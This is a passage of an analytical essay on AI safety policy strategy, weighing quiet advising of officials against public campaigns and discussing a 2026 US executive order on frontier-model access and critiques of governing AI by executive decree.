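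In June 2026, Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles grew alarmed, and an order changing American policy followed without any visible demand from voters. But the warnings that reached Bessent came from Amazon and, by Leicht's account, from banks worried about cyber-attacks. The episode is good evidence that a few officials can change a policy, but weaker evidence that patient AI safety advisers are the ones who persuade them.

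The founder conceded that an election can end this kind of access, which is its main weakness. The officials who wrote Biden's order had learned that in January 2025. He also expected to have to postpone much of his centre's strategy if the United States refused to cooperate through 2028.

Another person working in French AI policy argued that public campaigns attract criticism when they go wrong, but nobody outside the room can correct a bad private memo. If only three or four officials matter, one careless group can damage their trust in every other group without the others finding out. Advisers also have a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects, since they could lose the relationship by raising them, so an adviser might spend years gaining a minister's trust and then be too cautious to use it.

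ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour has made a related objection to CeSIA's practice of measuring its success partly by how often official documents adopt its recommendations. Officials are most likely to adopt language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that an organisation has adjusted to the government's views. CeSIA's founder took this criticism seriously. He had also written in a draft that the general public had no power, but he withdrew the claim before publication, citing the American revolt against data centres and child safety, which governments had put at the top of their AI agendas because voters cared about it. CeSIA uses a poll showing strong French support for limits on AI to assure advisers that such limits are politically safe.

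### Preparing for the next opening

Whittlestone treats governments' loss of interest in AI safety as possibly temporary. She assumes that priorities and leaders change for many reasons, most of them outside advocates' control. She therefore advises advocates to keep making their case, look for policies that also serve other goals, and have proposals ready for when interest returns.

She wanted safety measures that genuinely served other goals too, and warned against passing them off as something else. One of her examples was using AI to develop vaccines, which would help against engineered diseases and also appeal to a government that wanted growth. Another was testing institutes, which tell officials what the technology can do, whether they fear it or want to use it. Both governments kept their institutes for much the same reason. She also recommended preparing for crises, and warned that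 AI could soon make attacks on essential services much more frequent.

In 2025 she expected that a startling new capability or a serious failure might revive interest, and both happened in the United States in 2026. Her prediction was vague about timing, but it was better than Leicht's on this point. In a summer interview in ChinaTalk, *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Leicht said the administration reacted abruptly because years of not building expertise had left it without a milder way to respond.

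He also thought the June order was designed too narrowly around cyber-attacks. Defenders can use early access to a model that finds software flaws to repair them, but even with early access, nobody could prepare vaccines against every new pathogen a model could design. A proposal written in advance for several kinds of risk might have avoided this problem, if the officials designing the scheme had known about it and wanted it.

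By then Leicht had moved closer to Whittlestone and to the supporters of inside work. In February 2025 he had declared that the strategy of putting experts in front of decision-makers was largely finished. But in April 2026 he recommended that specialists and politicians settle the rules for frontier models before voters became strongly interested, and over the summer he said that good policy needed only "almost technocratic, policymaker-level awareness". The change is understandable, since Mythos had frightened officials more than any briefing had.

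Leicht acknowledged that keeping such a subject out of public debate raised a democratic problem, and answered that elected representatives should have time to produce a policy that voters could then judge. This is only partly satisfactory, because if the specialists' agreement rests on an executive order, a new president can revoke the order before voters know it exists, as has already happened.

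In March, Leicht called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. In the summer interview he still rejected an indefinite halt, mainly because he thought no government would knowingly crash the stock market. But he thought there could be a good version of a coordinated slowdown that moved some computing power from training new models to using existing ones.

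Leicht expected politicians to say little before the midterms and then feel obliged to act in 2027. Evan Swarztrauber, the former FCC adviser, said in October that Republicans might turn to tougher AI bills if they lost the Senate as well as the House, according to Broadband Breakfast. They lost both, but the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

### The argument against policy by decree

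Adam Thierer, who had proposed the moratorium on state AI laws, blamed Biden's use of an executive order. In July 2024, six months before the order was revoked, the Republican platform promised to repeal it. Thierer called this "an unsurprising backlash" and said that the White House should not have tried to make AI laws "by executive decree", as reported in the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. His remark touches on two problems with bypassing Congress, which makes an order easy to revoke and gives opponents a reason to revoke it.

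The revocation supported his view that the order could easily be undone. It is less clear that the order itself provoked the repeal. Trump revoked it along with many unrelated orders, and he might well have revoked a more modest AI order too.

Defenders of Biden's approach can also argue that he had no better choice, because none of the AI bills in Congress seemed likely to pass soon. His order lasted fifteen months and at least produced some reports on training runs and rules for government use of AI, parts of which survived. Thierer's objection would be stronger if Biden had chosen an order over a bill that Congress was likely to pass.

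Opponents of AI regulation also objected to laws passed by elected legislatures. Thierer's moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws passed in the ordinary way, so he objected partly to the content of the rules. Like Biden, Trump has relied on executive orders, first to attack state AI laws and then to arrange early access to frontier models. If Thierer is right about decrees, the next president could revoke the oversight that returned in 2026 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.
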